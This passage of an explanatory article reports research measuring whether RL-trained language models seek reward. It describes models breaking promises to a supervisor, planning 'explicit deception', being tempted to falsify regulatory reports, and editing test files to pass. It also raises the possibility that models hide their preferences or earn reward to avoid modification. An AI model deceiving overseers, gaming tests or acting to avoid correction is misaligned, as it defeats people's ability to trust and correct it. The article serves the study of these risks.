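The second party is there because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like the same things and change its style to please them. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must want to obey EU law, and began writing comprehensions.

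To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it showed the user-pleasing version leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's leaning towards the grader. That is plausible, but it means a small gap does not reliably show which party a model favours.

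### Broken promises

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or copies of a model saved at successive points in training, from an o3 training run that aimed only at capability. Højmark and colleagues made 36 altered copies of each checkpoint, covering three style choices, six pairings of parties and both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training against every other party. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to anyone's wishes. The growth was clear in some sets of tasks and uncertain in others.

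The researchers then tested honesty instead of style. In one coding task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the job. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, based on about 300 runs per figure.

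| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate, so believing that the grader rewards completion did not make it dishonest. It kept its word when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, even though those documents also said that the leadership wanted the task done. In one selected run where it believed that the grader rewards completion, the model recalled that the leadership treated a broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that the tests would decide its grade, and planned what it called "explicit deception". A second task, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, also produced a gap that was small early in training and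 large late in training.

Højmark and colleagues checked whether later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, or reasoned for longer and so recalled more of them. They found that neither explanation adequately accounted for the growth in the style experiments.

### Models trained to hack their tests

Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had separately used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to this model and to the original. When the models chose between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original and 86 for the version that edited tests. For Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer, the corresponding gaps were 2 and 15 points. Redwood had already judged that Kimi learned the hacking less thoroughly.

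The documents never mentioned editing tests, and using a comprehension doesn't help with cheating, so the training seems to have taught gpt-oss-120b something broader than a trick with test files. Turner's distinction between gaming a task and wanting reward still holds as a matter of definition, since a model could learn to skip hard tests without considering a grader. But in this model, training that rewarded gaming the task also strengthened something that looks like wanting reward.

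Evidence from inside networks supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When Anthropic weakened the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. The model had therefore been using that representation to earn reward.

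### What the measurements leave open

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that reinforcement learning leaves a model indifferent to what its grader rewards. They don't meet Turner's conditions for proving him wrong, although 87 per cent is above his threshold. The late checkpoint was not choosing between reward and the task, because it treated finishing the task as the way to earn reward, and it did not try to alter the reward signal. The results also don't show the long-range planning that Cohen's argument requires.

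Højmark and colleagues tracked reward-seeking during training in only one run of one model family, and most of their measurements used short programming tasks. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the 87 per cent figure is weak evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released. Safety training could weaken reward-seeking, but it could also teach a model that graders reward honesty. A reward-seeking model would then behave just as well for as long as it believed this.

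Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so a gap of zero in a new model might mean only that the training had failed to implant the beliefs. They found no clear case of a model doubting its implanted beliefs, but more capable models might notice the alteration and hide their preferences.

The gap also cannot distinguish a model that values reward for itself from one that earns reward to avoid modification or gain influence later, because both will follow the grader. An honest test could sometimes distinguish them: a model that values reward for itself should accept an offer that reveals its motives, while a model protecting some further goal should decline. But the offer has to be credible, because a model that suspects a trick may decline regardless of its goal.
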